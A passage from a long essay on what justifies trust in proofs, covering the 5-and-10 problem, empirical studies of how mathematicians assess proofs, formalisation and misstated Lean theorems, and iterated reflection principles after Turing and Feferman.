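An agent that plays chicken also chooses wrongly in some worlds. Suppose action 2 always pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0. By an argument from Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent would take action 1 only if PA had proved that it would not. PA therefore proves that action 1 pays 0, and the agent takes action 2. Anyone who believes that PA is sound would expect 10 from action 1, because a sound system does not prove that an agent won't take an action it does take. As in the consistency example, this judgement relies on trusting PA.

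Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can reason badly about its actions even when it is uncertain which one it will take. An agent that is sure it will not take an action cannot calculate the probability of what would follow, since this would mean dividing zero by zero. Real hardware is never perfectly reliable, so the agent could always leave some small chance of taking any action. This makes the calculation possible, but it does not guarantee a reasonable result. Suppose an agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect going right to be disastrous, because it would be malfunctioning. If that is why it goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong, even though its probabilities are well defined.

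In a stronger version of the idea, the agent occasionally takes each action, at moments it cannot predict, and learns from the results. Over many similar choices, this teaches it that taking the ten yields 10. But it learns only the results of actions taken unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might do the applicant very little harm, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it and would have little reason to punish it. But an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

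cousin_it raised a different objection when a reader suggested randomness as a cure for spurious proofs. In some problems the world contains a second copy of the agent, for instance inside a predictor. If both copies use the same random source, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself. If the sources are independent, the random actions of one copy reveal nothing about the other, and the agent faces the original logical question again.

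*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests that, for each action, the agent should instead consider a copy of itself that must take that action at this particular decision, and ask how well the copy would do. A person reading the code of U does something similar when they treat the agent's output as a blank and fill it in with different values. A commenter on the post observed that the proposal works by restoring a clean separation between the agent and its world. An agent that is part of its world, and may have copies or near-copies elsewhere in it, does not start with that separation.

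### Do people ever reason like this?

An obvious objection is that nobody has ever taken five dollars over ten because of Löb's theorem. Some writers disagree and claim that people make the five-and-ten error all the time, by choosing badly and then taking the choice as evidence that it was good. This failing is real, but it is ordinary rationalisation. The person invents a reason and could find out that it is false, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem has a proof with no false step.

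People may come closest to the agent's reasoning with this informal argument: "I always take the larger amount, so if I took the five, the five would have to be the larger amount." Hardly anyone would be persuaded. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* remarked that "I always take the larger amount" is an empirical claim, and that taking the five would be evidence against it. The formal agent cannot reject its premises this way, because they are the code of the two programs and remain true whatever it does.

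Demski and Garrabrant accept that people easily take the ten, and think this needs explaining. People can have odd beliefs about the option they turn down. Someone sure of taking the ten might answer "I'd have to be blind!" if asked about taking the five. This belief is harmless because it leads them to take the ten. The formal agent has an equally absurd belief about the ten, which keeps it from discovering that the ten is better. It seems hard for a person to end up in that position, but attempts to write down a formal reasoner keep producing agents that do. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands.

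Another commenter on the same post argued that the difficulty does not depend on Löb's theorem or on any particular agent design. An agent about to take the ten must still consider the case in which it takes the five. It would have reasoned its way to that decision too, so it has to assume something about what that reasoning was. People seem to manage without settling this question, by thinking about the money rather than their own reasoning.

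## What do working mathematicians go by when they accept a proof?

Mathematicians rarely work with formal proofs, unlike the proof-searching agents of decision theory. The proofs in their journals mix ordinary language with symbols, leave out steps the author expects readers to supply, and usually don't specify a formal system. Accepting such a proof takes judgement at nearly every line, and much of that judgement is intuition in Turing's sense, made without conscious reasoning. If these judgements are a ground for trust, it matters how far mathematicians agree on them and how often they are wrong.

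### Do mathematicians agree on which proofs are valid?

Mathematicians sometimes gain a high level of conviction from examples or from authority, and sometimes a proof they have read does not fully convince them. This differs from the usual picture, in which they become certain of a theorem only by following a deduction. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos contrast three reasons for believing that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Someone may have read it in a textbook, or have tried examples such as 3 + 5 and 7 + 7. Or they may see that sorting each odd number of objects into pairs leaves one object over, and that the two leftover objects make a final pair. Only the last reason is a proof. Mathematicians can consistently find examples persuasive and still deny that the examples prove anything.

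Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe a survey of 40 German mathematicians, who said on average that in their daily work they frequently accept a theorem if its proof appeared long ago and nobody has contradicted it since. Full professors said they relied less on the community and its journals than PhD students did. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, researchers gave nine mathematicians six arguments and attributed them either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. The mathematicians' verdicts on identical arguments changed with the attribution. This may be sensible, since an expert who skips a step can probably fill it in, while a student may not know how.

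Even when mathematicians examine the argument itself, they don't always agree. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Those who had accepted it were then shown an objection raised by other mathematicians. Most did not change their minds, so they had not simply missed a flaw they would have considered fatal. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

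A later study limits that conclusion. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The participants were divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods of inference. This is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier result, because a calculus proof for undergraduates is not unusual. But the earlier study used a single argument, so although it shows that mathematicians can disagree about an elementary proof, it doesn't show how often they do.

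Opinions vary more on whether a proof is a good one. According to *As Thurston Says*, 112 mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives described a short proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which states that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein report widespread disagreement about the proof's beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. By contrast, in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement about which ones explained it better. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because comparing two proofs does not require people to use a rating scale in the same way.

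Gödel thought intuition was as trustworthy as eyesight. The comparison holds up fairly well for ordinary proofs, but these 109 mathematicians split over a short argument in a way that people with good eyesight would not split over a short line of print.

### How can anyone be certain of a long proof?

An argument that goes back to David Hume gives a reason not to be sure of any long proof. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a chain of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Mathematicians do make such errors, and Henri Poincaré called himself "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes". Still, they are often surer of a theorem with a long proof than of any single calculation.

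Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, offer a two-part explanation. A proof is a network more than a chain, because later steps keep returning to earlier ones, and readers reason along its links in both directions. They reason deductively from premises to conclusions, and abductively from a conclusion they find credible back to the claims that would make it true. For example, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell proved that 1 + 1 = 2 after hundreds of pages of preliminaries. Because everyone already believed the sum, getting the right answer was some evidence that the preliminaries were in order. Viteri and DeDeo also point to a study of advanced doctoral students who were comfortable using computed examples to raise their confidence in a statement, even after ample time to examine a valid proof of it.

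The model is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Each claim in the proof is labelled true or false, and a simulated reader goes over the claims one by one, about ten times each. For each claim, let D be the number of directly linked claims with the same label minus the number with the opposite label. If D is negative, the reader switches the claim's label to match the majority. Otherwise the reader switches it with probability

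1 / (1 + e^(2βD))

where β is the strength of the links. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that it carries the label "true".

When D is 1, the formula gives the error rate for a single step. If that rate is one in a hundred, the chance of a switch is about one in ten thousand for D = 2 and about one in a million for D = 3. So a few neighbours that agree make a claim much less likely to switch than any one of them could alone. The influence of one claim on another fades exponentially with distance along each path between them, but the number of paths can grow exponentially too. Once the growth in paths makes up for the fading, confidence spreads through the whole network. Viteri and DeDeo call the resulting jump to near certainty an epistemic phase transition, which cannot happen in a simple chain.

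To find out whether real proofs have the right structure, they examined 48 proofs written in Coq, a program that helps mathematicians construct formal proofs and checks them. The theorems range from Pythagoras's to the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map). They also coded five human texts by hand: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, a standard algebra textbook, a recent paper in group theory and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Coq version of Euclid has nearly 400 steps for every numbered claim in the Greek text. In both sets, a typical claim rests on only a few others, but a small number of claims are reused hundreds of times more than average, which creates the extra paths.

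The simulated reader began with a mild bias towards believing each claim. With an error rate of 1% per step, its belief in the final theorem exceeded 99.9% for 21 of the 48 Coq proofs, and the lowest figure was 93.2%. Its belief in the four-colour theorem was 98.9%, even though that proof's network has 12,407 claims and a chain of that length would almost certainly contain an error.

Among the human texts, Euclid and Apollonius came out above 99.9%, but the three modern texts reached only 94 to 96%, which is less than the 99% reliability of a single step. Viteri and DeDeo attribute the result for Wiles's proof to missing links, since authors do not mention every common lemma each time they use it. That is plausible, and 94% is still far above the roughly 24% that a chain of the proof's 142 claims would give. Even so, the effect is weakest in the networks built from what modern mathematicians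 wrote down.

The networks also fall into modules, groups of claims with many links inside the group and few to the rest. A reader can become sure of one module while still doubting the others. This fits the distinction mathematicians often draw between small errors and big ones, which would make no sense if a proof were just a list of deductions that a single mistake invalidates. Someone who knows the area can probably repair an error deep inside a module, but an error in a claim that joins two modules is more likely to make the whole argument fail.

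Confidence in intuition strengthens belief in a proof only up to a point. In the four-colour network, with deductive steps 90% reliable, overall belief rises above 90% as the reader's confidence in backward reasoning approaches 99%, but falls below 90% again when that confidence reaches 99.99%. If a reader with so much faith in intuition comes to doubt the conclusion, the doubt spreads back through the whole proof, and no deduction can reverse it. Too much faith in deduction has a similar effect, since one doubtful early step then discredits everything after it. Viteri and DeDeo call this the abductive paradox.

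The model describes how belief might form but does not show that the belief is justified. No human readers took part in the test. Disbelief spreads through a network as easily as belief, so whether the reader ends up believing the proof depends on their initial bias. A proof with a real error could produce the same jump to certainty. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that they would need a collection of invalid proofs to see whether fatal errors leave a recognisable trace in the network.

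### Does a good proof have to be formalisable?

A common view is that an informal proof is correct if one could turn it into a formal proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's definition that a proof is rigorous if it is, or could be, written out in logical notation as a series of inferences from the axioms of ZFC. Philosophers call this the standard view. Since ordinary proofs look nothing like formal ones, its defenders differ on how close the connection has to be. Hamami holds that the translation must be routine, while Jody Azzouni holds that an informal proof need only indicate that a formal one exists. Azzouni thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct.

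Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that being formalisable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. It is not sufficient because a formal proof may establish something that interests nobody, or do so in a way that nobody understands. They quote the geometer William Thurston, who thought the controversy over the 1970s computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

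They argue that it is not necessary because no particular system can be the standard, though they accept that mathematicians could probably formalise any proof they had finally accepted, if need be by inventing a new system for it. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA, for example, is good mathematics but cannot be carried out in PA. They add that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute over a new proof by formalising it. One exception is Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. Referees could not fully certify the proof, and Hales then led a project that completed a formal one in 2014.

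Weatherall and Wolfson's last argument concerns failed proofs. In *Analysis Situs* (1895) and its supplements, Poincaré founded algebraic topology, the study of shapes through algebra, and made many errors. He claimed that only the three-dimensional sphere passes a certain algebraic test, then discovered another space that passes it. This led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which shaped topology for a century until Grigori Perelman proved it. They hold that the mistaken claim did more for mathematics than many correct theorems.

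A defender of the standard view can reply that this changes the subject, because the view is about how a proof justifies belief in a theorem, and proofs may have other merits. Jeremy Avigad, one of its best-known defenders, argues that the qualities people value in informal proofs also help them recognise which arguments they could formalise. He also argues that ordinary methods tolerate small slips, so a proof with a minor error can still lead to a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself and that justification ultimately needs correct arguments, so the two sides are closer on justification than they first appear.

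There is still disagreement about whether formal or informal correctness comes first. Weatherall and Wolfson regard logic as a mathematical theory of what mathematicians do, comparable to a theory in physics. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted. On this view, calling a proof wrong just because it does not fit a formal system is like calling Mercury's orbit wrong because it departs from Newton's prediction. This is a convincing account of where trust in proofs began, since people accepted Euclid's proofs for two thousand years before there was a formal system to put them in. But it does not show that formal checking has no authority now, and Weatherall and Wolfson themselves allow that a failed attempt to formalise a proof can expose an error, much as an engineer's calculation can expose a weak bridge.

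### When a proof ends in a contradiction

A formal derivation from accepted axioms doesn't oblige people to believe its conclusion, since they can reject an axiom instead. Gottlob Frege faced this choice in his attempt to derive mathematics from logic. His Basic Law V states, roughly, that two concepts determine the same set exactly when the same things fall under both, and in his system every concept determines a set. In 1902, while the second volume of Frege's work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the concept "set that is not a member of itself". The set it determines would be a member of itself exactly when it wasn't, which is a contradiction.

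Because Frege's system contained a contradiction, it also proved that 0 = 1, but nobody came to believe that. Frege wrote in an appendix that one of the foundations of his building had been shaken, and he blamed Law V, which he said had never seemed to him as evident as his other laws. Intuition had supported both Frege's assumptions about sets, which people found natural, and their certainty that 0 is not 1. Russell's derivation showed that they could not keep both, but it did not determine which to give up, so they kept the belief they were surer of.

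In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who had long doubted the principle of induction, announced a proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. Within days Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error in the proof, and Nelson withdrew the claim.

Russell's argument takes a few lines, and everyone who checked it found it correct. Nelson's was long and intricate, and its conclusion was that PA, which mathematicians had relied on for generations without trouble, is inconsistent, so it was reasonable to suspect the argument before the axioms. This is the backward reasoning that Viteri and DeDeo describe, and it has the danger they point out, since mathematicians would at first suspect a correct proof that PA is inconsistent too. The rejection of Nelson's proof was more than prejudice because his critics found a particular step that fails, and he agreed with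 them.

### When a checked proof proves the wrong statement

Proof checkers such as Coq and Lean remove nearly all doubt about whether the steps of a proof are valid, but they do not check whether the formal statement being proved means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The usual rule "if a − b = 0, then a = b" therefore fails for natural numbers in Lean, and someone who forgets the convention may turn a hard question into an easy one. An author can also write down assumptions that nothing satisfies, from which any conclusion follows trivially.

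In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, wrote a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's open questions. The problem concerns writing large whole numbers as sums of powers of given bases. The proof was valid for the problem as the website worded it, but that wording lacked a key condition, which Erdős had included in some of his papers and left out of others. Without the condition, the answer follows from a known result, and the proof did not address the harder version. Problem 728, which AI tools solved in January 2026, was also worded defectively, and contributors to the website first had to reconstruct what Erdős had meant.

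Rechecking the proof for problem 124 could not have revealed the trouble, because the proof was valid. Like a spurious proof about an agent's own choice, it did not answer the question people cared about. Avigad's statement of the standard view allows for this, since he writes that competent mathematicians can come to agree that a formal claim expresses the theorem in question, and that agreement is an informal judgement. Mathematicians who use a proof checker therefore no longer need intuition to judge the steps of the proof, but they still need it to judge the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter and easier to examine.

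### How often are accepted proofs wrong?

No one has a good figure for how many published mathematics papers contain a flaw, but the one repeated most often is half. Greiffenhagen, writing on how mathematicians check correctness, traces it to a remark that an unnamed former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* made "somewhat in jest" and that Philip Davis reported in 1972. A reader's comment on the blog post *what is the error rate for published mathematical proofs* (2013) passes on a version from the mathematics educator Michael de Villiers, in which about half of the proofs were incomplete or contained errors, "although the theorems they were purported to prove were essentially true". This version also cites an unnamed former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, so it is probably the same anecdote rather than separate evidence.

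Maurice Lecat's 1935 list of 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians is better documented, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate either. It doesn't show how many correct proofs appeared over the same period, and it can include only errors that somebody had noticed.

If the second half of the editor's remark is right, mathematicians are better at recognising true theorems than at writing correct proofs of them. An old quip about the topologist Solomon Lefschetz is that he "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof". The four-colour theorem is a famous case that fits. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof until Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890. Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and the four-colour theorem itself turned out to be true.

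In other cases the result was wrong as well as the proof. Poincaré's test for the sphere does not work. In 1938 Lev Pontryagin published a topology calculation with the wrong answer, though the methods that grew out of the problem became central to the subject. Augustin-Louis Cauchy and his contemporaries regarded their work on continuous functions as rigorous, but later mathematicians had to add missing conditions. Viteri and DeDeo mention a subtler danger in the long history of faulty proofs of Euler's formula for polyhedra (corners minus edges plus faces equals 2). The steps seemed so obviously true that readers overlooked flaws in the more basic claims those steps relied on.

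Weatherall and Wolfson know of no case where an error in a central and widely credited result took more than a century of active research to find. This is somewhat reassuring about theorems that many people use, because a false one will eventually conflict with something else. It is much less reassuring about the many papers that few people read closely and nobody builds on, where an error may remain.

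## Can trust in a system be added to it as an axiom, again and again?

Mathematicians who trust PA can express that trust by adding its reflection schema to PA as axioms. They have as much reason to trust the resulting stronger system, so they can repeat the step. In his doctoral thesis, Turing asked how far this leads. He hoped that, with the step repeated, intuition would be needed for only a single, clearly marked task.

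### A theorem that needs trust in PA

Besides the consistency of PA, the first step yields theorems about ordinary whole numbers, the best known of which Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

Goodstein's theorem states that the following procedure reaches 0 from every starting number. We write the number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, until the expression contains no number above 2. For instance, 19 becomes 2^(2^2) + 2 + 1. We then change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in the same way with powers of 3, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1, and so on. From 19, the first step gives 7,625,597,484,990. From 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and reaches 0 only after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

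The proof uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are followed by ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The first ordinal beyond all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is ε₀. A descending sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. The proof replaces the current base in each Goodstein number with ω, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. So the ordinals descend even while the numbers grow, and the sequence has to end.

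PA proves this for each individual starting number. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) explains that Gentzen showed PA proves induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀, and that this result can be formalised in PA. So PA also proves that every case of Goodstein's theorem has a proof in PA. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the theorem itself.

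The reason is easier to see for a wider class of sequences, in which the base can jump by larger amounts according to a simple computable rule. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) proves that, over PA, the claim that all these sequences end is equivalent to the claim that no simple computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. Gentzen's procedure turns any proof of a contradiction in PA into another with a smaller ordinal attached. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would give an endless descent. A proof in PA that there is no such descent would therefore yield a proof in PA of PA's own consistency.

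To get from "every case has a proof" to "every case is true", one has to trust PA. The following axioms, one for each formula φ(x), express the trust in the form needed here:

∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x))

Here □φ(x) means that PA proves the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into φ. Logicians call this list uniform reflection, and call the simpler list □φ → φ local reflection. With uniform reflection, Goodstein's theorem follows at once from what PA already proves. Local reflection is too weak to prove the theorem. Each of its axioms follows either from a proof of φ in PA or from the truth that no number codes such a proof. Adding truths of the second kind to PA does not help it prove that faster-growing calculations end, and Goodstein sequences last too long for PA to prove that they all end.

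Anyone who accepts the argument with ordinals already has a proof of Goodstein's theorem and does not need reflection. But for someone who accepts only PA, the theorem follows from a belief about PA that they probably held all along.

### Beyond the finite stages

Let T₀ be PA, and let each later system consist of the one before it plus uniform reflection for that system. If T₀ is sound, so is T₁, and then so is T₂. Each system proves that the earlier ones are consistent but does not prove its own consistency.

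Putting all the finite stages together gives a system T_ω. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every proof in T_ω is already a proof in some T_n, and T_ω is sound too. T_ω proves that each T_n is consistent, but it does not prove the single statement that every T_n is consistent, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. Adding reflection for T_ω gives T_(ω+1), and the construction continues through ω·2, ω² and beyond.

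At each stage, the reflection axioms mention provability in the system reached so far, so a machine must be able to recognise that system's axioms. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) therefore restricts the construction to ordinals that have an effective presentation. Ordinal notations, which are programs that name the stages, provide such presentations. In the logician Stephen Kleene's system, there is a name for 0, and from the name of any ordinal one can form a name for the next. The name of an ordinal such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, is a program that outputs names for an increasing sequence of ordinals with ω as its limit.

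Many different programs name the same ordinal, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) stress in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that what a system proves can depend on which program names its stage. Two programs may output the same sequence even though PA cannot prove it. The reflection axioms built from them are then different sentences with different consequences.

### Turing's program for ω

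In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing used this dependence to prove a theorem about truths of the form "every number has property P", where a machine can check for each number whether it has P. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. For every such truth, Turing found a name for ω such that the system at the next stage, ω + 1, proves it.

The ordinary program for ω outputs names for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Turing's program does the same, except that it first checks whether each number has P. If a number lacks P, the program outputs a bogus name B, constructed so that B is its own successor. A system at stage B would have its own soundness among its axioms, so by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent.

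Suppose that every number has P. Then the program never outputs B, so it correctly names ω, and T_ω is sound. The consistency of T_ω is a theorem at stage ω + 1, and we can use it there to prove that every number has P. If some number lacked P, the program would output B, and T_ω would include the inconsistent system at stage B, which contradicts the consistency of T_ω.

This proof is short and valid, but it contains no information about P. Turing wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". His example was Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had yet proved. One could derive it in this way even if it were false, though the system would then be inconsistent. To trust the derivation, one would first have to know that the program names an ordinal. It does so only if it never meets a counterexample, so knowing this amounts to knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true.

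Turing had also hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the smallest ordinal at which it becomes provable. That requires all names for an ordinal to lead to the same theorems. He proved that, with almost any reasonable notation, no construction of this kind can both meet that requirement and prove all the truths it was meant to reach. He had expected to need large ordinals with simple names, but the ordinals he got were small and their names were complicated and artificial. In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch calls the results equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing.

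### Feferman's theorem

Turing's theorem does not cover statements of other forms, such as the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Pakhomov and colleagues report that Turing conjectured a similar result for every truth of arithmetic. Feferman, in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962), refuted the conjecture for local reflection but proved it for uniform reflection. With uniform reflection, for every true sentence of arithmetic, some notation for an ordinal no larger than ω^(ω^(ω+1)) leads to a system that proves it.

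According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), Feferman's difficult proof uses uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation to imitate a rule with infinitely many premises. The rule lets one conclude that every number has a property after proving it for 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA with a computable version of this rule proves every arithmetical truth, but no person or machine can write out infinitely many premises.

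Pakhomov and colleagues found a simpler proof that shows more clearly where the truth of the sentence is used. From any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a program that puts numbers in an order. This order has no infinite descent, and so represents an ordinal, exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along the order yields induction along it, and φ follows from that induction. They also show that, with Kleene's notations, stage ω² + 1 is enough for any truth of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", which covers the conjecture about pairs of primes if it is true.

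Pakhomov and colleagues regard this low bound as a negative result. It means that the smallest ordinal at which a sentence becomes provable does not measure the sentence's strength, since a contrived notation can encode the information instead. With natural notations, the number of repetitions does reflect a system's strength, and logicians use it to compare systems.

According to *Consistency of formal systems*, a post on a logic mailing list, Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that some routes through the notations repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that have notations and still miss some truths of the simple form Turing considered. Other routes reach every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a route is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Feferman emphasised that this limits what the theorem can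 contribute to our knowledge.

### Where the judgement comes back

Turing wanted to find out how much intuition one could eliminate given unlimited ingenuity. In his construction, every step of a proof is mechanical except recognising that a program names an ordinal. This makes clear where a proof relies on intuition, which he considered a merit. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it names an ordinal.

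A program that lists some of the legitimate notations, and no illegitimate ones, would not solve the problem either. A machine could collect the theorems of all the corresponding systems into one sound formal system. By Gödel's first theorem, that system would miss some arithmetical truth. By Feferman's theorem, some legitimate notation leads to this truth, so the program must have left that notation out. Mathematicians therefore still have to make the kind of judgement they make when they trust PA, but now about notations, and in the contrived cases this is as hard as the original mathematical question.

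People recognise the standard notations for ω, ω² and ε₀ without difficulty, and repeating reflection along them leads to theorems that PA does not prove. These gains also depend on the soundness of the starting system, because repeating reflection preserves soundness but cannot create it. Turing did not know whether all the arithmetical theorems of the system he had extended were true, and he thought it would be "most unsound" to use the resulting construction as a foundation.

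### Does accepting PA commit anyone to reflection?

Each step so far has assumed that people who accept a system should also accept reflection for it. Philosophers call this the implicit commitment thesis. *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer, 2022) quotes Walter Dean's formulation, which says that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to further statements in its language that are independent of those axioms. It seems odd to accept all of PA's axioms and then refuse to say that their consequences are true.

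Brauer defends the thesis for theories that are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. Someone who doubts that φ holds if PA proves it needs a plausible case in which PA proves φ and φ is false. One of the axioms would then be false too, which would be a reason to doubt the axioms. The argument assumes it is certain that whatever follows from correct axioms is correct. This is very plausible, but someone who questioned reflection would probably question it as well.

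Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories with weaker support, because it would then imply that nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. Frege's system is a good reason to share this doubt, since Frege had respectable grounds for believing it before Russell's letter showed that it was inconsistent. Some philosophers hold instead that people are entitled to accept reflection without evidence for it, but entitlement is a weaker status than justification.

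Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, set out to derive the thesis from conditions that seem to assume less. They ask what must belong to the commitments of a person who accepts a system S, and propose two conditions:

- Invariance: if a fast algorithm converts proofs in S into proofs of the same theorems in another system, and a very weak arithmetic proves that it does, then the commitments of S are also commitments of the other system.
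- Reflection: if the same weak arithmetic proves that φ(n) is an axiom of S for every number n, then "every number x satisfies φ(x)" is a commitment of S.

Fix a formula φ. The derivation starts from the fact, noted earlier, that for each proof code n and number m, PA proves the sentence "if n codes a proof of φ(m) in PA, then φ(m)". Let PA* be PA with all these sentences added as axioms. They were already theorems of PA, so PA* proves nothing new, and a fast algorithm converts its proofs into proofs in PA. By the second condition, the general statement that φ(m) holds whenever some n codes a proof of it in PA is a commitment of PA*. By invariance, it is also a commitment of PA. The same argument works for every formula φ, so all of uniform reflection is a commitment of PA.

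The result is surprising because neither condition alone takes a person beyond PA. But someone who accepts PA because its usual axioms seem evident has not examined the infinitely many new axioms of PA*. They know only that each is a theorem of PA, and to accept them all for that reason, they must already trust what PA proves. Invariance therefore assumes some of the trust that the derivation was meant to explain.

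The two conditions require only one round of reflection. Łełyk and Nicolai also describe how commitments could give rise to further commitments, and prove that this yields every round before stage ω². They conjecture that it continues at least to ω^ω. The process must have some limit, because if accepting PA committed people to reflection along every legitimate notation, even those they could not recognise as legitimate, then by Feferman's theorem it would commit them to every truth of arithmetic.

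The same paper extends the argument to other theories, such as ZFC. The second condition relies on each number having a name, but most sets have none. If names are added only for the natural numbers, ZFC's commitments include its consistency and a form of uniform reflection restricted to numbers. Adding a name for every set unexpectedly makes the second condition too weak to yield anything beyond the original theory. Łełyk and Nicolai therefore prefer a new form of invariance, which applies to theories that translate into each other so closely that translating there and back recovers the original structure. They use it to derive a suitable form of uniform reflection again.

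### Reasons that stop at PA

Dean objected that people can have a coherent reason to accept a system without that reason supporting anything beyond the system's theorems. He called such a system epistemically stable. Colclough (2024), in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, focuses on the philosopher Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the truths one can perceive from a grasp of what the natural numbers are. Seeing that Gödel's sentence is true also requires the concepts of provability and consistency, and seeing that Goodstein's theorem is true requires infinitary ideas such as the ordinals. People who hold this view may still believe that PA is consistent, but their reason for accepting PA does not support that belief.

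Dean's other example was finitism, which accepts only what one can construct from finite sequences. William Tait argued that the finitist's theorems are exactly those of primitive recursive arithmetic, a system weaker than PA. Brauer replies that finitists can accept each axiom of this system but cannot grasp the system as a whole, because they lack the general concept of a function. They do not accept the system under any description, so the question of whether to trust it does not arise for them.

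This reply is convincing for finitism but does not carry over to PA, which is easy to describe. For PA, Brauer concedes that a very intelligent animal might understand the numbers well enough to accept the axioms but have no general concept of proof, and so not be committed to reflection. He therefore limits the thesis to creatures that have this concept, as people do or can. This restriction saves a useful version of the thesis but grants Dean's point that a grasp of the numbers alone does not lead to reflection.

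Dean added that reflection principles are usually equivalent to strong forms of induction along the ordinals, and that it seems implausible that everyone who accepts PA is committed to them. Brauer does not find this implausible, and thinks the disagreement comes down to conflicting intuitions. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds a range of arguments for the thesis inadequate, and suggests that a proof of a system's soundness should explain why its reflection principles are true, whether or not it gives anyone a reason to believe them.

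Colclough accepts that Dean's notion of stability and the original thesis probably cannot both be right, and looks for weaker versions that can. He builds on a proposal by Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza, who hold that anyone who accepts PA is committed to some basic principles about truth, stated using a word "true" that PA's language lacks. These principles add no theorems about numbers, so a follower of Isaacson can accept them.

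Whether the basic principles lead any further depends on how one understands induction. Some people accept induction only for properties that the language of arithmetic can express, and for them these principles do not yield the consistency of PA. Others accept induction for any property they understand, including truth. They can argue that the axioms are true and that each rule leads from truths to truths, and conclude by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true.

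## What justifies trust in one's own reasoning if no proof does?

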